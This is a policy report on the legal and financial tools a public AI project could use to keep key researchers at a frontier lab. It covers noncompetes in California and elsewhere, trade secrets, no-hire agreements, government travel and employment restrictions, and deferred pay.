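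Void noncompetes were still useful to employers because many employees did not know they were void. Two laws that took effect in January 2024 address this. The California Legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023) makes void noncompetes unenforceable regardless of where and when they were signed. It also forbids employers to try to enforce them and lets employees sue for damages and legal fees. The other law makes it unlawful to include a noncompete in an employment contract. The legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026) notes that public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. For twelve researchers that comes to up to $30,000, which is little to a frontier lab. Lawsuits from the researchers would be a stronger deterrent. A contracting officer also could not sensibly ask a contractor to break state law.

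Courts in other states do not always defer to California law. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Boston betting company DraftKings, moved to Los Angeles in 2024 to work for a competitor. A federal judge in Massachusetts enforced his one-year noncompete anyway, including in California, and an appeals court agreed. A researcher who moves from Boston to San Francisco could have the same problem.

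The San Francisco lab might exploit this by choosing another state's law in its contracts. California generally bars employers from imposing that choice on people who work there, but it makes an exception for employees whose own lawyers negotiated the term, as a star researcher's lawyer probably would. A Delaware judge gave weight to that exception in 2018. California has since made it unlawful to ask an employee for a promise not to join a rival, so the lab would still be relying on a Delaware court to enforce one.

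### Owners, partners and current employees

California does allow noncompetes when someone sells a business. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008) lists sales of shares in a corporation under the same exception. The buyer has paid for the business's goodwill, meaning its reputation and customer relationships, and the seller could take it back by opening a competitor. Owners who sell all their shares may therefore agree not to carry on a similar business in the area where the company operated, for as long as the buyer carries one on there.

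Similar rules cover partners who leave a partnership, as Ogletree Deakins explained, and members who leave a limited liability company. A lab could conceivably reorganize and make its twelve researchers members, but a court would closely examine a membership that gave them no real ownership.

Employees also owe their employer a duty of loyalty while they work there, and section 16600 leaves that duty in place, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers. In 2020 a California appeals court ruled against two employees who had run a competing business on the side, upholding their promise not to compete while employed. The San Francisco lab can therefore stop its training lead from advising a rival on weekends, but only until the lead resigns.

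This also weakens garden leave in California. Garden leave is a notice period in which a departing employee is paid but does no work and may not start elsewhere. The lab can offer the lead six months' pay to stay at home, and the lead may accept. But if the lead wants to quit at once, a contract term keeping them employed against their will would look very much like a noncompete.

### What if the project bought the lab?

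Suppose the public project buys the San Francisco lab for $40 billion instead of hiring it. The training lead owns 0.1% of the shares and receives $40 million. As part of the sale, the lead signs a contract directly with the project, promising not to work for a rival for three years.

The promise might well be enforceable. In *Vacco Industries v. Van Den Berg* (1992), a California appeals court enforced a noncompete against a senior officer who had sold 3% of his company for $500,000. The training lead's percentage is far smaller, but the payment is 80 times as large and could hardly be called a token sum. A judge would want to know whether the lead had sold a genuine share of the business. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a clinic had made a doctor buy 9% of its shares and agree to sell them back when he left, and the court treated the arrangement as a sham. The lab would risk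 the same result if it handed out shares the week before the sale to bind people.

The three years would have to run from the sale. In *Fillpoint v. Maas* (2012), a man sold his shares in a video-game company, promised the buyer not to compete for three years, and went to work for the company under its new owner. His employment agreement barred him from competing for another year after he left. He resigned after three years and joined a competitor, and the court refused to enforce the extra year. So the project could use a noncompete to cover a three-year program, but not the year after each researcher leaves.

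Many of the people the project needed would fall outside the exception. Researchers whose shares had not vested, or who joined after the purchase, would have sold nothing. A researcher who kept some shares would not have sold "all" of them, as the exception requires of an individual owner. The project would also have to keep the business going. If it closed the lab's commercial products and used the staff only for government research, a rival could argue that nobody was still carrying on a similar business.

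The sale exception is still the strongest way to keep a California researcher from joining a rival after employment ends. It doesn't help a project that only hires the lab or takes a minority stake in it.

### Other places where labs employ people

Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, will soon restrict noncompetes almost as strictly as California does. Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026) reports that all noncompetes there, including existing ones, will become void on June 30, 2027. If the project started work this month, a Washington noncompete would protect it for less than seven of its 36 months.

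Cates (2026), in *Washington State Bans Non-Compete Agreements*, notes that Washington keeps an exception for the sale of a business, but a 2024 amendment limited the exception to people buying or selling at least 1% of the business. In the $40 billion purchase, a 1% stake would be worth $400 million. This requirement would exclude the training lead and probably most of the other eleven.

New York courts enforce noncompetes that protect a legitimate interest and are reasonable in length and geographic area. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a near-total ban in December 2023. In 2025 the state Senate passed a bill that exempted people paid $500,000 a year or more, so it would still have allowed noncompetes for many senior AI researchers.

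Florida has gone in the opposite direction. Its 2025 CHOICE Act lets employers hold people who earn more than twice the local average wage to a noncompete or paid garden leave for up to four years. The employer must give them a week to consider the agreement and tell them they may consult a lawyer. If a covered employee joins a rival, the court must issue a preliminary order to stop them, and the employee has to produce clear and convincing evidence to get it lifted.

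Four years is longer than the project's whole contract. But no leading frontier lab has its headquarters in Florida, and the researchers would have to agree to move there knowing what they were giving up. If one of them later took a job in San Francisco, courts in Florida and California could reach opposite conclusions.

State law still decides whether a lab in the United States can use a noncompete to stop a researcher from joining a rival. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a nationwide ban on new noncompetes for almost all workers. A federal judge in Texas set the ban aside that August, before it took effect, holding that the agency had no power to issue it. In September 2025 the FTC abandoned its appeal and opened a public inquiry into noncompetes instead.

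| Place | Noncompetes for senior researchers in late 2026 | What may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Void, and unlawful to include in an employment contract | Nothing imminent |
| Washington | Allowed above $126,858.83 a year; presumed limit of 18 months | Void from June 30, 2027 |
| New York | Enforceable if reasonable | Legislators have tried twice to restrict them |
| Florida | Enforceable for up to four years | Nothing imminent |
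| United Kingdom | Enforceable if the employer shows that they are reasonable | The government has promised legislation |

A multinational project would also face different rules in Europe. France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay former employees while a noncompete is in force. In Germany, the payment must be at least half the person's former pay, and the restriction can last up to two years.

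### Google DeepMind's paid year out

In English law, as in California, a noncompete is unenforceable by default, but an English employer can enforce it by showing that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that around 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting about six months. Courts uphold noncompetes longer than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances.

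London-based Google DeepMind uses noncompete clauses. In 2025 Business Insider (as excerpted by Slashdot) reported, citing four former employees, that some of the company's British staff could not work for a competitor for up to twelve months after leaving. The company put some people on extended, paid garden leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quoted a former employee who called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign someone who could not start until then.

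Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, advised researchers not to sign such contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. Google defended its contracts as meeting market standards and said it used noncompetes selectively to protect legitimate interests, ITC.ua reported.

Garden leave can be worth the money for an employer that mainly fears a rival. If the rival releases a new generation of models about every ten months, a researcher who arrives a year late will know little that is still secret about the generation they left. But if the twelve researchers earned $2 million each and all left, a year's garden leave would cost $24 million, almost half the lab's annual fee. If the project accepted that pay as an allowable cost, taxpayers would pay all twelve for a year in which they did no work.

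British law on noncompetes may soon change. On October 9, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate so that noncompetes would no longer stop promising startups from hiring. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the speech gave no scope or timetable, and that financial firms wanted the rules adjusted but not abolished. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW on the day of the speech, observed that the government clearly intended to do something but that nobody yet knew what. On November 5, *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) still described the proposals as upcoming.

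AI startups had pressed for the change. In September, Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders. *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account, adds that the letter also attacked garden leave and long notice periods. It also reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to look at restrictions such as long notice.

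Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026) reports that the British competition regulator favors banning noncompetes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. Highly paid researchers would then still face noncompetes, only shorter ones. Burnham's stated purpose of letting innovators move freely, however, points toward releasing them. Even an outright ban might change less than the startups hope. Ward-Brennan (2026) argued in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that firms would turn to garden leave instead, so a ban that left long notice periods alone could leave DeepMind's staff waiting almost as long as before.

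### Could a federal contract override California law?

A US project's contract might require the San Francisco lab to obtain noncompetes from all twelve key persons. Federal law preempts, or prevails over, conflicting state law, so the lab could argue that the contract displaces section 16600.

A contract term alone is a weak basis for arguing that federal law displaces state law on noncompetes. The most helpful precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that his family could not sue the manufacturer under state law over a design the government had approved in reasonably precise terms. A federal contract can therefore displace state law where the two seriously conflict. But the military had to choose some hatch for its helicopter, whereas the lab can do the project's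 research without noncompetes. The contracting officer would also have trouble identifying a federal policy that favors them.

A formal regulation would strengthen the argument, as two Supreme Court cases on milk prices show. In 1943 the Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum price against a dairy that supplied an Army camp, because Congress had not clearly provided otherwise. In *Paul v. United States* (1963), it refused to let California enforce similar minimum prices, because by then federal purchasing rules required officials to buy competitively. A regulation that required noncompetes for designated AI projects might prevail over state law in the same way, if Congress had given some agency the power to issue it. Whether Congress has done so is uncertain after the FTC's defeat in Texas.

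Congress would have a strong argument that it can override California law by statute, but a majority in both houses would have to be willing to restrict the careers of a small group of researchers.

The project could also try to escape California law by moving to a federal enclave, but its legal argument would be weak and expensive to test. A federal enclave is land over which a state has given the US government exclusive authority, such as the Presidio in San Francisco, a former Army post that California ceded in 1897. New state laws generally do not apply in an enclave, so the 2024 laws might not apply in the Presidio. But state laws already in force at the time of a cession usually continue until Congress replaces them, so California's 1872 rule against noncompetes probably still applies there. The training lead's next job would also be outside the enclave, where California courts would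 apply California law.

### Trade secrets

Labs that cannot use noncompetes can still protect their trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If a training lead copies the lab's unpublished code and takes it to a rival, the lab can sue both the lead and the rival. But the lab has no claim if the lead takes only an unusual ability to tell when a training run is going wrong, because general skill belongs to the employee.

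Some courts outside California have gone further. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months, although nobody had shown that he took any documents. The court reasoned that he could not do the new job without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans, an argument known as inevitable disclosure.

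A California appeals court rejected inevitable disclosure in 2002, in a dispute between two lock manufacturers, because the doctrine would give employers, after the fact, a noncompete that the employee never agreed to. The federal trade secrets act of 2016 does not help the San Francisco lab either. Under that act, a judge cannot stop a person from taking a job, and can attach conditions to it only if there is evidence of threatened misuse beyond what the person knows.

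AI companies are filing trade secret suits anyway. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the trend to competition for engineers and the limited protection that other intellectual property law gives to AI. The results have been mixed so far. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI after several employees moved there. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

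Apple told a court in August that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its proprietary information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Even if Apple proves these allegations, its remedy will concern the information, and the employees will not have to return to Apple.

The threat of a suit may still make a rival more careful about whom it hires. Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026) made this point about Ontario, where most noncompetes are banned but recruiting from a competitor still carries legal risk. A careful rival will hire the training lead anyway, but will tell the lead to bring no files.

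### Agreements between employers not to hire

If a contract cannot stop researchers from joining rivals, the project might ask the rivals not to recruit them. Silicon Valley companies have tried this. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach each other's employees, and the companies agreed to stop. In 2015 four of them agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of about 64,000 workers, or roughly $6,500 a person before legal fees.

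The Justice Department now regards a no-hire pact between competitors as a possible crime when it serves no wider collaboration. European regulators have become stricter too. In 2025 the European Commission fined two food-delivery companies €329 million for a cartel that included an agreement not to hire each other's staff. A public project that asked five frontier labs not to recruit its twelve people would be asking them to take a serious risk. Plaintiffs are already watching for deals between labs. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit, unrelated to hiring, in which AI users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development.

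Antitrust law is more lenient when a restriction supports a genuine joint project. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld one nurse-staffing agency's promise not to solicit another's employees, because the two had been working together to supply hospitals. If the public project hired two labs and required them to share staff and methods, a promise not to poach each other's employees during the work could be lawful for the same reason.

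A no-hire agreement between two labs might still fail under California law. In 2007 a California court refused to enforce a consulting firm's contract that barred a client from hiring any of the firm's employees for a year, though the court left open whether a narrower version would survive. Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California* notes that section 16600 applies to "every contract" that restrains someone's work, including a doctor's settlement agreement. Since 2024, the section has also covered contracts to which the restrained person is not a party, such as an agreement between two labs that names a training lead in an appendix.

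The San Francisco lab can't even rely on a promise by the lead not to recruit colleagues. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) cites a 2018 case between the same two nurse-staffing agencies, in which the court doubted whether the older, more permissive approach to such promises had survived *Edwards*. This is a significant gap for a project that fears losing a close-knit group, as Google did in August.

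### Do noncompetes keep people where they are?

Employers who use noncompetes tend to differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing their staff turnover would be weak evidence of what noncompetes do. Two changes in state law allow a better test.

Michigan banned noncompetes in 1905. In 1985 its legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while passing a broader antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) uses patent records to compare job changes among inventors who worked in Michigan before the repeal with those among inventors in states that still refused to enforce noncompetes. Job changes among the Michigan inventors fell by about 8% relative to the other group. The drop was larger among inventors with firm-specific skills and among those who specialized in a narrow technical field, and both descriptions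 fit people who train frontier models.

Hawaii, by contrast, banned noncompetes for employees of technology businesses in July 2015. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) compared these employees with workers the ban did not cover. After the ban, the technology workers' mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires rose by 4%.

The two results agree fairly well, and both effects are modest. Suppose 15% of the San Francisco lab's researchers would leave each year without noncompetes. Over three years, the project should expect to lose 4.6 of its twelve key persons. If noncompetes cut the annual rate by 8%, to 13.8%, it should expect to lose 4.3, or about a third of a person fewer.

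This probably understates a noncompete's effect on someone who has signed one, because the studies' averages include many people who had not. The effect at frontier labs could also be larger or smaller than at Michigan's carmakers. Frontier labs have only a few direct rivals, so a noncompete would block most of the attractive jobs, but those rivals can afford to pay a researcher to wait a year.

Enforcing noncompetes may also drive talent away. In later work on the Michigan repeal, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that inventors, especially the most productive ones, became more likely to move to states that did not enforce them. London labs compete with San Francisco labs for researchers, and a candidate with offers from both can count a year's enforced absence against the London one.

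### What a barred researcher does instead

A researcher who cannot join a rival can still leave the project. In *The Firm Strikes Back*, Marx (2011) interviewed inventors and surveyed about a thousand engineers, and found that people who had signed noncompetes were more likely to leave their technical field when they changed jobs. The training lead might start a company in another industry or take a long holiday, and neither would help complete the project's model.

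Noncompetes can also make the lead harder to replace. The best candidates probably work for other frontier labs. If those labs can also enforce noncompetes, a successor from DeepMind might not start until a year after accepting the job, when a third of the project's contract term has passed. California's rule, which lets the lead leave quickly, also lets the lab quickly hire a successor from a nearby rival.

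A noncompete could even hurt the project, because researchers would normally make that promise to the lab. If the lab performed badly and the project wanted to move the work to a competitor, the researchers who knew the project best could not follow it. A project that hires a lab in London or New York should therefore make the lab agree in advance to release its key people from their noncompetes if the work moves elsewhere.

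## Can governments restrict by law where researchers may work?

Several governments restrict where certain scientists and officials may work or travel, regardless of their employment contracts. Nearly all of these laws concern foreign countries. Such a law could make it a crime for the San Francisco lab's training lead to take certain jobs in Shanghai, but the lead could still resign or join a rival lab in the same city.

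### The US rule on chip work in China

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department announced that "US persons" would need a license for some kinds of work that helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rule took effect five days later. US persons include citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, and anyone physically in the United States. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

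The chip provisions in the current text of eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* cover people who authorize or carry out deliveries of certain goods, or who service those goods. They exempt clerical work and people working for companies based in the United States or listed allied countries, unless the company is majority-owned by Chinese owners. They do not ban employment at a Chinese chipmaker as such, and they don't mention AI research.

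Another part of the same regulation does cover employment. A US person needs a license for any job they know may assist certain foreign weapons programs, or military intelligence in China and several other countries. Officials refuse licenses for military intelligence work by default. The training lead could probably join an ordinary Chinese AI company without a license, but not a team the lead knew was building models for Chinese military intelligence.

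Companies went further than the chip rule's wording required. The large Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory asked employees who were US citizens or green card holders to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*. Asia Times relayed a Taiwanese report that American engineers from three equipment suppliers had begun leaving Chinese factories. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) said that not every US person in Chinese semiconductors had to resign, but that people were acting on how they expected officials to enforce the rule.

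Nobody seems to have counted the departures. Evertiq cited an estimate of 43 American senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Gordon (2022) wrote in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of executives, who might have to choose between their citizenship and their job.

Gerald Yin, the founder of the chip-equipment maker AMEC, gave up his US citizenship. AMEC's annual reports listed him as American for 2022 and Chinese for 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025). He may have had reasons other than the rule. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reported only that he was selling shares to pay taxes connected with the change. But someone who lives in China and gives up US citizenship is generally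 no longer a US person, so a researcher determined to do the work can escape the rule by making a large personal sacrifice.

### Former intelligence employees

In 2021 three former US intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges, brought under export-control and computer-crime laws, over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. The next year, Congress passed a law that directly restricted taking such jobs.

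A US law restricts foreign employment for people who held posts that the head of an intelligence agency designated because they gave access to especially sensitive information. These people may never work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria, and must wait 30 months before working for any other foreign government. The restrictions also cover companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. A knowing and willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The Director of National Intelligence can waive the restrictions.

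The law counts an agency's contractors as employees. If an American intelligence agency ran the public project, it could therefore designate the training lead's post and keep the lead from working for foreign governments for 30 months. It could not use this law to keep the lead from joining a privately financed American lab. The law could also keep former intelligence staff from joining a multinational project, because a lab financed largely by other governments might count as a forbidden employer.

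### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's law on strategic industries, in force since August 2022, lets a company ask the government to designate specialists who handle strategic technologies. The first list of these technologies covered chips, displays and batteries. The company can then sign a contract restricting a designated specialist's moves to foreign competitors, and can ask the government for the specialist's travel records. The restriction applies only if the specialist signs, so it is closer to a government-backed noncompete than to a direct ban. The law's heaviest penalty, at least five years in prison, is for leaking strategic technology abroad.

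A Korean case shows how long it can take to enforce a noncompete. A chip researcher left SK hynix in July 2022 with a two-year noncompete and later joined its American rival Micron. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there and to pay 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day he disobeyed. By then the noncompete had less than five months left. SK hynix relied on an ordinary contract, so the case is not evidence about government designation.

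Taiwan requires people who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding to get official approval before visiting mainland China. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the work. The fine for going without approval is NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000.

The requirement does not cover travel to the United States. When Lo Wei-jen, a retired senior vice president of the chipmaker TSMC, joined Intel in 2025, TSMC sued him over his noncompete agreement and its trade secrets. If the San Francisco project copied Taiwan's rule, it would also have no control over a researcher who left for a lab in London.

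### China's published rules

China has gone furthest in restricting AI researchers' movements, but some of the reported restrictions do not appear in any published law. The State Council's Order No. 841 took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the authorities to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person violates technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 6 requires written notice of the reasons and of how to seek redress, unless notice could affect matters such as national security or a criminal investigation.

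Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, read this as requiring a violation, so that officials cannot ban someone from leaving merely because of that person's occupation or employer. They add that a ban imposed after a violation has no fixed length. The Japanese export-control body CISTEC (2026) reads Article 4 more broadly, as a legal basis for bans whenever someone may endanger national security. The wording better supports the lawyers' reading. The difference may be small in practice because, as the Georgetown law professor Mark Jia warns in The New Indian Express' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026), the broad meaning of national security could easily deprive people of the promised procedural protections.

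The number of AI researchers who could commit such a violation depends on which technologies China controls. In October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson told Xinhua (2026) that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that the controls would not cover methods already public through papers or open-source releases. A DeepSeek researcher could therefore discuss published work abroad, but might break the rules by explaining an unpublished method on the list. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation could count as an export, and to review the plans of employees leaving for foreign competitors.

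China also restricts companies that send people abroad. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, outbound investment rules in force since July cover sending technical staff to other countries, organizing people to work there and training them across borders, when these activities involve prohibited exports.

### Reported travel controls in China

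Before Order No. 841, Chinese agencies had begun telling some AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad, according to a Bloomberg report that cited unnamed people and was carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). The agencies reportedly chose people for their importance to the country rather than their rank. Song and Guan read the new order as creating no general approval requirement of this kind, so the legal basis for the agencies' instructions is unclear.

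The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that researchers must hand their passports to their employers. It cites the same Bloomberg report, but the text ThePrint carried describes passport collection only at state-owned companies, so the claim needs better evidence. According to Newtalk (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. It was not clear how many families this affected.

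The best-documented case is Manus, a startup that moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. In March 2026 Chinese officials summoned its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing and questioned them about foreign investment rules. The officials then told both men not to leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* added that they could still travel within the country. China blocked the sale in April. It routinely uses such bans on people it may investigate, according to Fortune (2026).

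China's travel controls have not stopped researchers from changing employers inside the country. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team over the past year, and about 30 of them went to rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Some of these moves probably came before the controls. But DeepSeek, where the controls are reportedly among the strictest, has also lost key people to domestic rivals.

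### Secrecy duties that last

If the San Francisco project involves classified work, the agreement that its researchers sign to get a security clearance will forbid them to reveal classified information without permission. That duty continues after they leave the job and lose the clearance. Disclosure can also be a crime.

The government can enforce these promises strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency for review, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not allege that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take all of his profits.

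A secrecy agreement limits what a person may reveal, and Snepp remained free to work for any publisher. The training lead could likewise join a rival immediately and honor the agreement by not revealing the project's classified methods. The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, so the duty of secrecy would not cover what the lead learned at the lab before the project began.

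Secrecy can still reduce a researcher's value to a rival. If the lead spent three years on methods that no commercial lab is allowed to know, a rival that hired the lead would gain only the lead's judgment and older knowledge. This helps a project whose managers fear leaks, but it may also make researchers who expect to return to commercial work less willing to join.

### Why these laws leave domestic rivals alone

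| Rule | Who is covered | What it restricts | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export rule | US persons | Certain support for advanced chip factories in China; jobs known to assist listed weapons or military-intelligence uses | Up to 20 years in prison |
| US intelligence rule | Former holders of designated posts | Work for foreign governments and companies they control or largely finance | Up to five years in prison |
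| South Korean law | Specialists designated at a company's request | Moves to foreign competitors, if the specialist signs a contract | Mainly what the contract provides |
| Taiwanese law | People who worked on core technologies with government funding | Unapproved travel to mainland China | Fine of up to NT$10 million |
| China's Order No. 841, Article 4 | Citizens who violate technology-export rules | Leaving the country | Exit ban of no fixed length |

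Governments justify these restrictions by the danger that another state will gain sensitive knowledge. When a researcher moves between two San Francisco labs, the knowledge stays in the United States, so that justification doesn't apply. Wartime controls on quitting, like Britain's, were instead meant to keep essential work staffed. To keep staff this way in peacetime, a project's leaders would need a new kind of law, and they would have to explain why one lab's need for twelve people outweighs those people's freedom to leave.

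### Which country could restrict whom?

Suppose seven of the twelve key persons are US citizens or permanent residents, two are Indian citizens on work visas, and the other three are a British, a French and a Chinese citizen. The United States, Britain and France pay for the project.

The US export rule would cover the seven wherever they went, but the other five only while they were in the United States. If the British researcher resigned and flew home, Britain would need its own law to restrict that person's next job. France would also need its own law, and European Union law would make it hard to stop a French citizen from taking a job in Germany. India isn't a member of the project and would have no obvious reason to restrict its citizens on the project's behalf.

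Article 4 also lets China impose an exit ban of six months to three years on a citizen who returns after illegal activity abroad that endangers national security or interests. If officials decided that work on a rival government's AI project met that description, the Chinese researcher could be barred from leaving after a family visit and miss the rest of the contract.

The member states could pass matching laws. A 2024 Australian law is a partial model. It requires many former defense staff to get permission before working for a foreign military or government, but exempts work for the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Exempting allies makes such a law easier to accept, but it would also let a researcher leave the San Francisco lab for a competing project in another member state.

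### Objections to restricting researchers

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may limit that right by law where national security requires it. Under that test, a short restriction on someone who knows specific secrets is much easier to defend than a ban based only on someone's talent.

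A country can also keep a scientist from leaving without getting the scientist's work. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, and then prevented him from leaving for five years. He could not do secret work for the US government during that time, so the United States got no weapons research from him. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile program, though the delay may have made what he had learned in the United States less current.

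Restrictions may also deter recruits. Bloomberg's May report warned that China's travel controls could make it harder for AI companies to recruit and retain people, and could lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Nobody has yet published figures that test this prediction. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' article argues that open societies should retain researchers through better funding, civic purpose and carefully designed security safeguards rather than copy China's coercive controls.

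A new law also gives people a reason to leave before it takes effect. Order No. 841 came into force 46 days after China published it, and a bill in Congress would usually take months to pass. All twelve researchers could find other jobs in that time. The project could instead make the restriction a condition of access to its secrets, so that it applied only to people who accepted it. This would be fairer, but the researchers with the best offers elsewhere would be the most likely to refuse.

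## Can pay and shares hold a researcher?

If a project can't forbid the San Francisco lab's training lead from leaving, it can still try to make leaving expensive. Labs already do this by promising money that employees get only if they stay.

### Deferred pay and the stay condition

Frontier labs pay senior researchers largely in shares, which vest, or become theirs, in stages. At American technology companies, vesting typically takes four years, and nothing vests until the end of the first. A researcher with a $20 million grant would get $5 million of shares after completing the first year, but nothing if they quit in the eleventh month. The rest vests monthly or quarterly. Companies often make further grants so that a valued employee always has unvested shares to lose by leaving.

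A retention bonus is cash for staying until an agreed date. The employer can pay it on that date, or pay it at the start and demand it back from anyone who leaves early.

The training lead has a financial and personal reason to stay as long as

W + U + N ≥ O

where W is the salary still to come, U is the value of unvested shares and unpaid bonuses, N is what the job is worth to the lead beyond money, and O is the best outside offer. Both sides of the inequality must cover the same period. Vested shares don't appear in it, because the lead keeps them either way.

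Suppose that over the next two years the lead expects $2 million in salary and $9 million in vesting shares, and values working with the same colleagues at $2 million. A rival must offer more than $13 million. Without the unvested shares, any offer above $4 million would be enough.

Deferral has more than tripled the price of leaving, but a rival that values the lead researcher at $20 million can offer $14 million and still gain from the hire. Companies often openly compensate senior recruits for what they forfeit, through a signing payment or a new grant. Deferral stops only rivals for whom the lead isn't worth the extra money. If the lead leaves, the lab at least keeps the forfeited shares.

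The hold also weakens over time. U shrinks at every vesting date unless the lab makes new grants, and it shrinks faster if the share price falls, which tends to happen when the lab is in trouble and most needs its people. Paying all twelve key persons a bonus on the same date, such as the end of the second year, would also give a close-knit team a convenient time to leave together. Staggering the dates would avoid this at little cost.

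### Why the researcher can reopen the deal

Oliver Hart and John Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, studied an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but cannot credibly promise to keep working on the project. Once the investor has paid, the entrepreneur can threaten to quit unless the investor accepts a smaller return. The investor can seize the equipment, but it may be worth much less without the entrepreneur.

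In a simplified example, a project costs $80 million and will produce $100 million with the entrepreneur, or $40 million without. If the entrepreneur threatens to quit and the two sides split the $60 million difference equally, the investor ends up with $70 million. An investor who foresees this will refuse to fund the project, even though it would have been profitable.

The public project is in the investor's position. By the end of the eighth month it will have reimbursed about $267 million of the lab's costs. If a large training run is half finished, the lead can ask for a raise, knowing that a refusal would put some of that spending at risk. The lead's promise to stay three years doesn't remove this threat, even if it was sincere, because no court will order the lead to work.

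A key-personnel clause can strengthen the lead researcher's bargaining position, because it puts in writing that the lead is essential. If the clause cuts the lab's fee when the lead leaves, a penalty meant to discipline the lab may also raise the lead's pay, because the lead can bargain for part of the money the lab would otherwise lose.

### What Google got for $2.7 billion

Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI, the startup that Noam Shazeer ran after first leaving Google, is probably the best-known attempt to buy a researcher back. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, describes the reported $2.7 billion as the price of Shazeer, key members of the Character.AI team and the company's technology. Formally, Google paid for a non-exclusive license to the technology, and much of the money went to Character.AI's investors. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving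 for OpenAI* (2026) notes that several other researchers also returned to Google through the deal. Shazeer, who owned a large part of the startup, reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal.

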